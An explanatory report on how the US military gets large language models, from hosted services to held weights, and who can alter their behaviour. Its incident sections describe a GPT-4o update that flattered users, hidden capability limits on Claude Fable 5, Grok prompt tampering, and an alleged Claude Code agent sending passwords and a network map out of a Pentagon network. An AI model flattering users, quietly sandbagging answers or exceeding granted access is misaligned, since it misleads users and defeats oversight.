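# Vendor-hosted AI models and government-held model weights in defense

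## What is the difference between calling a hosted model and holding its weights?

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests by producing text. Armed forces use such models to summarize reports, draft documents and analyze intelligence. They can get one in two basic ways. The first is to call a hosted model, which means sending each request over a network to servers that a company runs. The second is to hold the model's weights and run the model on their own machines. The weights are a file of learned numbers that software uses to produce the model's answers.

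Several arrangements lie between calling a hosted model and holding its weights, and the US Defense Department (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses some of them. Their differences are easier to understand by following a single request.

### From the officer's screen to the answer

Suppose a staff officer opens a chat page on a military network, attaches a long supply report and asks which units will run short of fuel next week. Before sending the request to the model, the application behind the page adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every user's request. These might set the format of answers or rule out certain subjects. The application also adds any earlier messages in the conversation, and it may fetch documents. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) on its Azure cloud, describes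 a feature that searches a data source the customer has connected and adds the results to the prompt. The officer's question can therefore reach the model along with many pages of text, most of which the officer never sees.

Separate software called a safety filter usually checks both the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and may block either. On Azure, the filter does this in real time, using thresholds in the service's configuration.

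The serving software then loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips, feeds in the assembled text and uses both to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the software is set to always pick the most likely fragment, repeated requests get nearly the same answer, while a looser setting makes the answers vary.

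The output may also call for a connected tool, such as a fuel database or a program that sends messages. The application then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and starts the calculation again. A wrong entry in the database will produce a wrong answer, however good the weights are.

Each of these parts shapes what the officer reads, and the officer can't easily tell from the screen which part did what. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, attributes the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. A refusal from commercial Claude could come from its trained-in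 behavior or from real-time safeguards, and the user would see much the same thing either way.

### What stays fixed and what can change in minutes

Using a model does not change its weights. The file stays the same whether the model has answered only the officer's question or a million others. Microsoft calls the models it hosts "stateless" because they store no prompts or answers, and it does not use either to retrain the base models. When a chat service appears to remember last week's conversation, the software around the model has saved the old messages and sent them to the model again. People can change weights by training the model further on new examples, but that produces a new file that somebody has to install.

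The parts surrounding the weights are ordinary text and software. An operator can rewrite a system prompt, lower a filter's threshold or disconnect a database in minutes. The system then handles the next request differently, even though the weights file has not changed.

According to the *Data retention* page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic requires human review by AWS as a condition of access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so customers must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. A single command changes the retention setting for a whole account in one region, and if the setting doesn't allow this, the service rejects requests to those models. An administrator can therefore cut off access for every user of the account in that region without touching the models' weights.

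Access to a hosted model can change abruptly. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block on Claude.

Even if a vendor promises to keep "the same model", an officer may get different answers from one day to the next unless the promise also covers the system prompt, the filter, the serving software and the tools.

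### Four arrangements

An API lets a user's software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. With a **commercial API**, the vendor runs the model on its ordinary commercial servers, and a government office is one customer among many.

With a **government-cloud service**, the vendor or its cloud partner runs the model in a data center accredited for government work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced such a service, a custom ChatGPT for the Defense Department's AI platform that runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure and keeps the department's data within the government environment.

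A **delivered model** is a vendor's fixed weights installed in a government-authorized system that a contractor or cloud provider runs. The vendor has no access after the handover. Claude Gov reached the Defense Department this way.

**Government-held weights** are weights that a government stores and runs itself. It may have trained the model, licensed it or downloaded open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to run. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, called open-source models "a new effort here at the department" in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). However, a contractor can also run an open model as a service without the government holding the weights.

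| Arrangement | Who has the weights file? | Who runs the servers? | Who approves a change? | Who can see the requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor; the customer chooses among the versions on offer | The customer, and the vendor within its terms of service |
| Government-cloud service | The vendor or its cloud partner | The vendor or its cloud partner, in an accredited data center | The operator, within the contract and the government's authorization | The government, and the operator as far as the contract allows |
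| Delivered model | The contractor or cloud provider; the vendor keeps its original | The contractor or cloud provider | The government, after it and the cloud provider have tested the new model | The government, and the contractor as far as the contract allows; not the vendor |
| Government-held weights | The government (and anyone else, if the weights are open) | The government | The government | The government |

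The answers in the third column are the least clear-cut. In the table, "a change" means a new set of weights or a new version of the service. A contractor that runs a delivered model may still be allowed to edit the system prompt on its own authority, depending on the contract.

### Why "hosted or held" is too coarse

Reducing the table to whether the model is on the company's premises or the government's gives the wrong answer in several real cases.

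OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments, with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs. The company keeps full discretion over that stack, updates the classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds) and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. The environment is the government's, but OpenAI still controls a good part of what the user gets back. This is OpenAI's own account, and the contract clauses it published concern permitted uses, so they do not confirm who operates each part of the system.

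Once a vendor delivers a model, it may have no part in running it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on Defense Department systems ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The evidence came from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government, which was the opposing party and had based its case on the claim that the company retained access, offered nothing to rebut them. When a contractor runs a delivered model, neither the vendor nor the government operates it, so the arrangement is neither vendor-hosted nor government-held.

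Even a commercial model can be hosted by a company other than its vendor. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, has one account per model vendor in each region, which AWS staff own and operate. The vendor delivers the model, and AWS copies the vendor's software into the account. The vendor has no access to the account, the logs or customers' prompts. The vendor therefore cannot replace the running copy itself, since AWS would have to install the new one.

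Microsoft makes a similar commitment for the OpenAI models on Azure. OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts there, although authorized Microsoft employees may read some that the monitoring system has flagged. According to a July 2025 copy of its documentation, Microsoft left automated filtering on by default in Azure's separate cloud for US government customers, but enabled only part of its abuse monitoring there and made the customer responsible for catching misuse. So who monitors the use of one company's models, and which filters apply, can depend on the service the customer uses to access them.

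A hosted service can also involve several companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Defense Department's cloud security rules, gives the example of provider A running its software on provider B's infrastructure inside provider C's data center. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide, applies to all three. The guide also allows for clouds that the government owns and a contractor operates. In that case, the government legally holds the weights even though a company's employees operate the cloud where they are stored.

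### Impact Levels, air gaps and authorization

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may handle, on a scale of Impact Levels (IL). DISA's current scale has four steps:

- IL2 is for public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect.
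- IL5 is for controlled information that needs stronger protection, and for unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

News reports and official statements also mention IL7, which DISA's guides do not define. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), the companion guide for customers, leaves missions above Secret to other policies. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says it covers highly restricted data. In May 2026, the War Department announced that eight companies would deploy their AI at both IL6 and IL7.

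An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. DISA requires an IL6 cloud to either stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. Only a standalone cloud is strictly air-gapped, though people often use the term for both kinds. A connected cloud is closed to the public internet, but users across the department's Secret network can reach it. In both cases the provider must keep the cloud's entire infrastructure separate from its other infrastructure, but DISA expects the cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering. Because the software is largely the same, a flaw in the commercial version may well exist in the classified one.

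A military office needs two approvals before it can use a commercial cloud service. First, DISA assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization, meaning the service is secure enough to host defense data at a given level. The authorization covers that specific service, not the company. Google Cloud's IL5 authorization, for instance, applies only to specific products and requires customers to use a particular configuration, according to its *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* page. An official on the customer's side then weighs the risk of putting the office's own data and mission on the service, and accepts that risk by signing an authority to operate. If the service runs on another company's cloud, its provisional authorization can lapse if that cloud loses its own.

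These approvals are based on controls for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and do not test whether a model gives sound answers about fuel. They also assign security responsibilities according to the hosting arrangement. When a provider runs a finished application, it secures everything from the physical network up to the software, while the customer secures its data, its user accounts and the settings it controls. A customer that rents servers must also secure the operating systems and applications it installs, and one that uses its own premises must secure the hardware as well. A government that moves the weights into its own data center to stop relying on the vendor therefore takes on all of this security work.

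Even when we know who must secure each layer, three questions remain for every row of the table: who can change the model's behavior, how fast a change reaches users, and how far the damage spreads if an attacker or a mistake corrupts one component.

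## Which arrangements do armed forces use?

The US Defense Department has used at least three of the four arrangements, but most of its personnel encounter only the government-cloud service. They reach it through GenAI.mil, a website where troops, civilian staff and contractors can use chatbots from several companies for unclassified work. On classified networks, the best-documented use of language models is in the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for sorting intelligence and identifying targets. Officials and companies have said much less about how the models in Maven run.

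| Deployment | Arrangement | What is documented | What is not public or not clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Government-cloud service | Google runs it on its own infrastructure, at IL5 | Whether the department can keep an older version when Google releases a new one |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Government-cloud service | It runs in a government cloud, apart from commercial ChatGPT, at IL5 | Whose cloud it is, and who approves a new version |
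| Grok on GenAI.mil | Probably a government-cloud service | The supplier and the IL5 accreditation | Who runs the servers, and which version of Grok they run |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Government-cloud service | Microsoft announced it in January 2026 | Which military offices use it |
| Claude in Maven, until 2026 | Delivered model | Anthropic had no access after the handover | When the last Maven user stopped using it |
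| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Unclear | A senior official says Maven's users have both | Who holds the weights and runs the servers |
| Air Force Research Laboratory models, before GenAI.mil | Probably government-held weights | A senior official says the laboratory developed them | Where the weights are now |
| A contractor's personal Claude account on a defense network | Commercial API | A press investigation alleges it | Whether it happened as alleged; the contractor's employer rejects the allegations |

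### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil, a portal with no model of its own, opened on December 9, 2025, with one tool, Google's Gemini for Government. At first it hosted a link to the department's version of Gemini, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reported that the department added two more chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, on August 31, 2026. Grok for Government is a version of xAI's Grok supplied by Starshield AI.

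All three have IL5 accreditation, so personnel may use them with controlled unclassified information. The services can set stricter rules. According to Military Times, Navy guidance forbids entering personally identifiable information or health records, but the Navy and Marine Corps also made GenAI.mil their mandatory platform for generative AI at IL5 and told commands to move to it by April 30, 2026.

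The intended work is mostly paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks. It said the same job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for combat use.

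In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Department of War claimed one million unique users after two months. It claimed 1.3 million by May 1. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put the number at 1.7 million at the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The department announced "over 1.7 million" on August 31, and another official repeated 1.7 million on September 22. Either growth had stopped over the summer or officials were reusing an old figure.

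Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that larger number as a senior official's claim. A site cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so the earlier figure of 1.7 million was probably out of date, or the officials were counting different things.

Far fewer people use GenAI.mil daily. James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said about half a million people seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The figures from May also suggest that many people barely used it. The department reported "tens of millions" of prompts from 1.3 million people over five months, an average of between 8 and 76 prompts per person. Mazol's half million is a better starting point than the total number of accounts for estimating how many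 people a bad update would mislead on an ordinary working day.

Officials also say that personnel have built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to the platform who said that it had no API access and that they could not build agents there. The officials probably mean different things by "agent". Google's Agent Designer lets users without programming skills set up an assistant for a particular task, whereas the official Vincent cites seems to have meant software that calls the model by itself and works inside other programs, such as an email inbox. If GenAI.mil offers only the assistants, a faulty model there would affect people mostly through the text they read, and would have fewer ways to act directly on other military systems.

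### Who runs the three chatbots?

Google runs Gemini for the department. Its government cloud uses the company's large commercial infrastructure and separates national security work from everything else with software controls, according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications and technology. Many other providers build separate data centers for government customers. Google Cloud calls its approach a "software-defined sovereign cloud environment" and promises that it never trains its public models on the department's data.

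Gemini on GenAI.mil is therefore the closest of the three to a commercial API. Its accreditation, access rules and treatment of data are different, but much of the hardware is the same kind that serves Google's ordinary customers. One advantage is scale, since serving three million people takes a great many chips. The drawback is that the separation depends on software working correctly.

Google's customers may also need to configure access to models. Each model receives requests at a network address called an endpoint. Models with endpoints that keep processing within the United States can support IL4 and IL5 without extra settings. Others have only a global endpoint, and Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* makes the customer responsible for blocking these models if its data must stay in the country. The models available to a user may therefore depend on an administrator's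 settings as well as Google's releases.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil is further from the commercial product. A defense official told Nextgov that controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the department needed a separate environment. A former official who had worked on such tests said staff have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The former official said DISA builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

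That account identifies DISA as the environment's builder but not who operates the servers day to day. OpenAI says only that the system runs in "authorized government cloud infrastructure". Amazon is a plausible host. OpenAI's list of accredited products includes its API in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work, at IL5. Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026) also reported that federal workers could already use one of the company's models there. Neither source states that ChatGPT Mil itself runs on Amazon's servers.

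OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Gov, which it describes as "self-hosted" on Microsoft's Azure. An agency that sets it up runs the chat application in its own Azure account, but the application sends its requests to a model that Microsoft hosts, and the agency does not get the weights.

Grok is the least documented of the three. The department's announcement lists Grok's features and accreditation but does not name the cloud or the company that operates the model. xAI and SpaceX, which Elon Musk merged earlier in 2026, did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

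Public sources do not establish whether the department has version pinning, which keeps a service on one named model version until the customer agrees to change it. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil had launched with GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon offer GPT-5.6 Terra. Google added Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026 while the model was still in preview. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that the same software would go to Gemini for Government users across the federal government. The department's Grok announcement lists three reasoning modes but no version number.

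So the department can often identify which version its people are using. None of these announcements covers whether the department can refuse the next version or how long the old one stays available.

### Commercial accounts on the side

The Defense Department's rules bar people from entering controlled information into commercial chatbots, but those who find the chatbots faster than government systems have a reason to break the rules. The official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil pays for Claude personally and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and the official did not describe putting government data into the home account.

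A more serious allegation appeared in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarizes a Wired investigation, which reported that a contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The tool reportedly worked there for about two months with administrative access, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but it has not clarified whether it denies that the connection existed. If the account is true, at least one commercial model had more power over a defense system than GenAI.mil's chatbots do, and nobody had approved the arrangement.

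### What the classified agreements cover

The May 1, 2026, announcement *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the eight companies that agreed to put their AI on the department's IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the companies behind the eight agreements as a mix of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. An infrastructure company may host another company's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, so the eight agreements do not necessarily cover eight different models. Oracle (2026) advertised openness and choice across all its technology.

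Michael did not say which suppliers would provide open weights. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, has said it develops open models. OpenAI and Google each publish some smaller models but keep the weights of their strongest models private. The announcement does not specify which of these models, if any, will run on classified networks.

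It also left the timing open. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still finalizing details, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which companies had full authorization. In July, Edwards wrote that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from most of these companies at IL6 and IL7, but seems to have confused the unclassified portal with the May agreements. In late September, Mazol still described expanding frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks, and to special access programs, as a plan.

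Some commercial models were available in classified clouds before May. In January, Microsoft announced in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds for the US government. But Michael has said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude, before it brought in more vendors. If he was right, military offices had made little use of what Microsoft offered.

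### The models inside Maven

Claude reached classified users through Palantir. The company owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although public money paid for its development (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper cited in September. Analysts use it to go through satellite images, drone video and other data. Language models help them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors, according to sources who spoke to the BBC.

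After the department broke with Anthropic, it had to replace a model that other software already depended on. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that Maven had made the change "months ago". But BBC sources cited by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* said the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the week before it confirmed, in October, that it had stopped. The original deadline had been the end of August.

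The two accounts are compatible if the late use came from the remaining 10%. In a late October piece, Toh and Mullins doubt that the military has weaned itself off the company at all, but part of their evidence is press coverage from March. The department's October confirmation is newer than that coverage, but it comes from an interested party.

Michael says that Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok, that they prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok is faster than either. He did not say how the replacements are deployed. OpenAI says its classified agreement is for a cloud service whose safety software the company operates itself. No public source confirms that this agreement covers Maven, but if it does, Maven's users have moved from a delivered model to one whose vendor still controls parts of the system around it.

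### Weights in government hands

The Defense Department relied more on its own models before GenAI.mil. Mazol said that when the second Trump administration began, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and the department had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places. He did not say whether the laboratory had trained them from scratch or adapted open weights. The number of users has since grown to at least 1.7 million, and that growth has come from models that companies host.

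Open weights could give the government back a little control. An office could run Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, two families of models with published weights, without owning a data center. Under Google's guidance, customers can deploy other developers' models on its cloud, but they are responsible for configuring and securing those models to the IL4 and IL5 standards. The office would then hold the weights and control which version it runs, but would still depend on Google for the machines.

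OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, are harder to classify. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons but belongs to the Energy Department, so this is not strictly a military deployment. The weights count as government-held if the laboratory stores them and runs the models itself. Even then, holding the weights would not give the laboratory the freedom of an open model, because a license can forbid it to retrain them or copy them to another machine.

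Reports in March 2026 also suggested that the Pentagon would build its own language models. None is among the chatbots it has announced for GenAI.mil.

### Other countries

Some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to the BBC's sources. They license the platform from an American contractor, so a decision by that contractor or by the US government about which models Maven may contain could affect them too.

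France's defense ministry has an agreement with Mistral, a Paris company. Buying from a French company reduces dependence on American ones, but if the ministry uses a service that Mistral runs, it still depends on a vendor, much as the Pentagon does.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military unit, Chinese or foreign, can download them without a contract. Such use is hard for outsiders to count because there may be no agreement to announce and no vendor record of the users.

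### Why the Pentagon wants several vendors

The department says it is adding suppliers to avoid depending on one. Michael called reliance on a single partner "irresponsible" and gave two reasons. A vendor may refuse to work on the department's terms, as he believes Anthropic did. Even without such a dispute, a vendor's model may fall behind, leaving troops with a worse tool than they could have had.

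Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems differ, and that this helps them judge what the tools can do. She also wants the Pentagon to train users against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

Toh and Mullins think that more vendors will not solve the underlying problem. They argue that the military mostly rents access to models, and so has limited capacity to oversee systems that shape life-and-death decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of the technology, especially the data systems, and they accept that this would cost more at first. "Renting" describes GenAI.mil well but a delivered model less well, since Anthropic could neither monitor nor change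 Claude after the handover. Their criticism does show a limit in Michael's plan, because a choice of three chatbots makes it easier for the department to leave a vendor but gives it no more control over the chatbots it continues to use.

A shortage of computing power is one practical obstacle to holding more weights. Stanley said in September that the department lacks the capacity for the AI that companies are building into everything, and that industry is short of it too. He wants models sized for each job so that they cost less to run. Smaller models would also be easier for a government to run on its own machines, although Stanley did not propose that.

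## Who can change or cut off a model that the vendor hosts?

The vendor can change any part of a model it hosts, and it can also switch the service off. It rarely needs the customer's permission to make a change, and the customer may not hear about it until something goes wrong.

The best evidence comes from a few commercial incidents since 2025, because the companies involved later explained what happened. No public source shows that any of them affected a military service. But a government-cloud service has the same parts as a commercial one, and someone at the vendor or its cloud partner has to maintain each part.

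### New weights under an old name

The weights take the most work to change because the vendor has to train a new version, test it and decide to release it. One careless employee is unlikely to do all that alone, but a company can still release a flawed version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, and the company believes the changes together weakened the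 main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it knew it had a problem. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

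The episode lasted about five days, from the new version's first answers to its last. OpenAI did not publish what share of users was affected, but it had completed the rollout, so presumably everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend got the bad version. Neowin reported that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, though not all of them would have used GPT-4o on those days.

Users noticed quickly because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. OpenAI hadn't announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and the model was still called GPT-4o. The company released five major updates under that name in the model's first year. A change that made a model slightly worse at spotting fuel shortages in a supply report could go unnoticed for much longer. (The general problem is old. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured changes in ChatGPT's behavior in 2023,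 on models that are now several generations behind.)

### Instructions that one person can rewrite

Anyone with edit access to a model's system prompt can change it without retraining the model. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorized change to the prompt for the Grok account that answers questions on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's statistics.

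Grok's talk of "white genocide" went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say what share of users was affected. It said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team and publication of its system prompts.

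Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. Late on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before requests reached Grok and accidentally restored old instructions. These included instructions to reply "just like a human," keep the exchange engaging, and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok echoed extremist posts as a result, and by July 8 it was praising Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI again did not say what share of users was affected.

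*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes the company's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, a few sentences of leftover text were enough to change the chatbot's behavior while the weights stayed the same.

A published prompt also doesn't show customers what else the vendor has changed in a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of different answers, but it was guessing from outside the company. A customer of a hosted model would be in much the same position.

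Proper review doesn't catch every bad edit either. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, the company ran broader tests, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to two other changes. From March 4 to April 7, the tool made the model reason less by default to shorten waits for answers. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not say what share of users was affected overall. The API was unaffected because all three changes were in the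 products built around the model, so an office that called Claude through the API from its own application would have avoided them.

### Faults in the serving software

Even customers who write their own instructions depend on the vendor's serving software, which sends each request to a server and calculates the answer. The vendor's engineers constantly adjust this software to save money or handle more traffic. In August and September 2025, three faults in it made Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to these faults alone.

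The first problem began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it far worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so the problem affected some users much more than others.

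The second fault was a wrong setting introduced on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally assigned a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2.

The third fault came from a change meant to improve how the software picks each next fragment of text. The new code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates instructions for the chips, and the most likely fragment was sometimes dropped from consideration. The same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12. It did not publish the overall share affected by the second or third fault.

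Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. This lack of access could be worse in defense, where a vendor may not be allowed to read any prompts. Someone on the government's side would have to recognize a bad answer and find a permitted way to send the example to the vendor.

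The faults also affected cloud platforms differently. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and the other two faults affected neither platform. But Bedrock was the last to get the misrouting fix, on September 18, two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it. This is only one case, but a separately hosted government service might similarly avoid some of a vendor's mistakes and wait longer for fixes.

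### Safeguards the user can't see

The cases so far were mistakes, except the May Grok case, which was an unauthorized act. The most telling case of 2026 resulted from deliberate company policy.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. If a request raised cybersecurity or biology concerns, the service sent it to a less powerful model and notified the user. Fable itself answered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but the service deliberately made those answers less useful without telling the user.

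Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document released with the model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and one critic called it "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and decided to make these safeguards visible. Goldman's report does not establish when the visible version took effect.

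A customer who had read the whole system card would have known that the policy existed but not which answers it had weakened. General testing would probably have missed the weakened answers, since the policy affected about three requests in 10,000, all on one subject. In April, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. It was responding to complaints about Claude Code and may not have had this sort of safeguard in mind. But the assurance was of little use to a Fable 5 user seven weeks later, and a defense office would do better to have such a promise in its contract.

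Vendors also change visible filters. Before Fable 5 returned on July 1 from a suspension (described below), Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique that had got around its safeguards. The company warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding, so a programmer could get fewer answers than in June from a model with the same name.

### What version pinning does and does not freeze

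Version pinning, which keeps a customer on one named version of a model, would have helped in only one of the incidents above.

| Incident | What changed | Duration | Share affected | Would pinning have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The weights | About five days | Not published; the rollout was complete | Yes, if the customer had pinned an exact version and not just "GPT-4o" |
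| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | A few hours | Not published | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | 16 hours | Not published | No |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | The serving software | Up to six weeks | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests for the routing fault; no overall figure for the others | No |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default settings, session history and the system prompt | Between 4 and 34 days for each change | Not published | No, but API customers were unaffected |
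| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A hidden safeguard | About a day until Anthropic reversed the policy | An estimated 0.03% of traffic | No |

Pinning a model version doesn't control how the vendor runs it. During the 2025 Claude faults, affected customers who had asked for Sonnet 4 by name still got Sonnet 4, but from the wrong servers. With Fable 5, pinning doesn't guarantee which model answers either, because a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user now gets a notice when this happens.

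A pin also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the old version running. The drawback of freezing everything is that the vendor would need the customer's agreement before repairing a fault or blocking a newly discovered attack. A more useful contract would list the parts that the vendor may change on its own, require notice for the rest, and allow emergency repairs if the vendor reports them promptly. It is not publicly known whether the Defense Department has a contract like this for GenAI.mil. Checking that a vendor follows such a contract is a separate technical problem.

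### What the defense agreements allow

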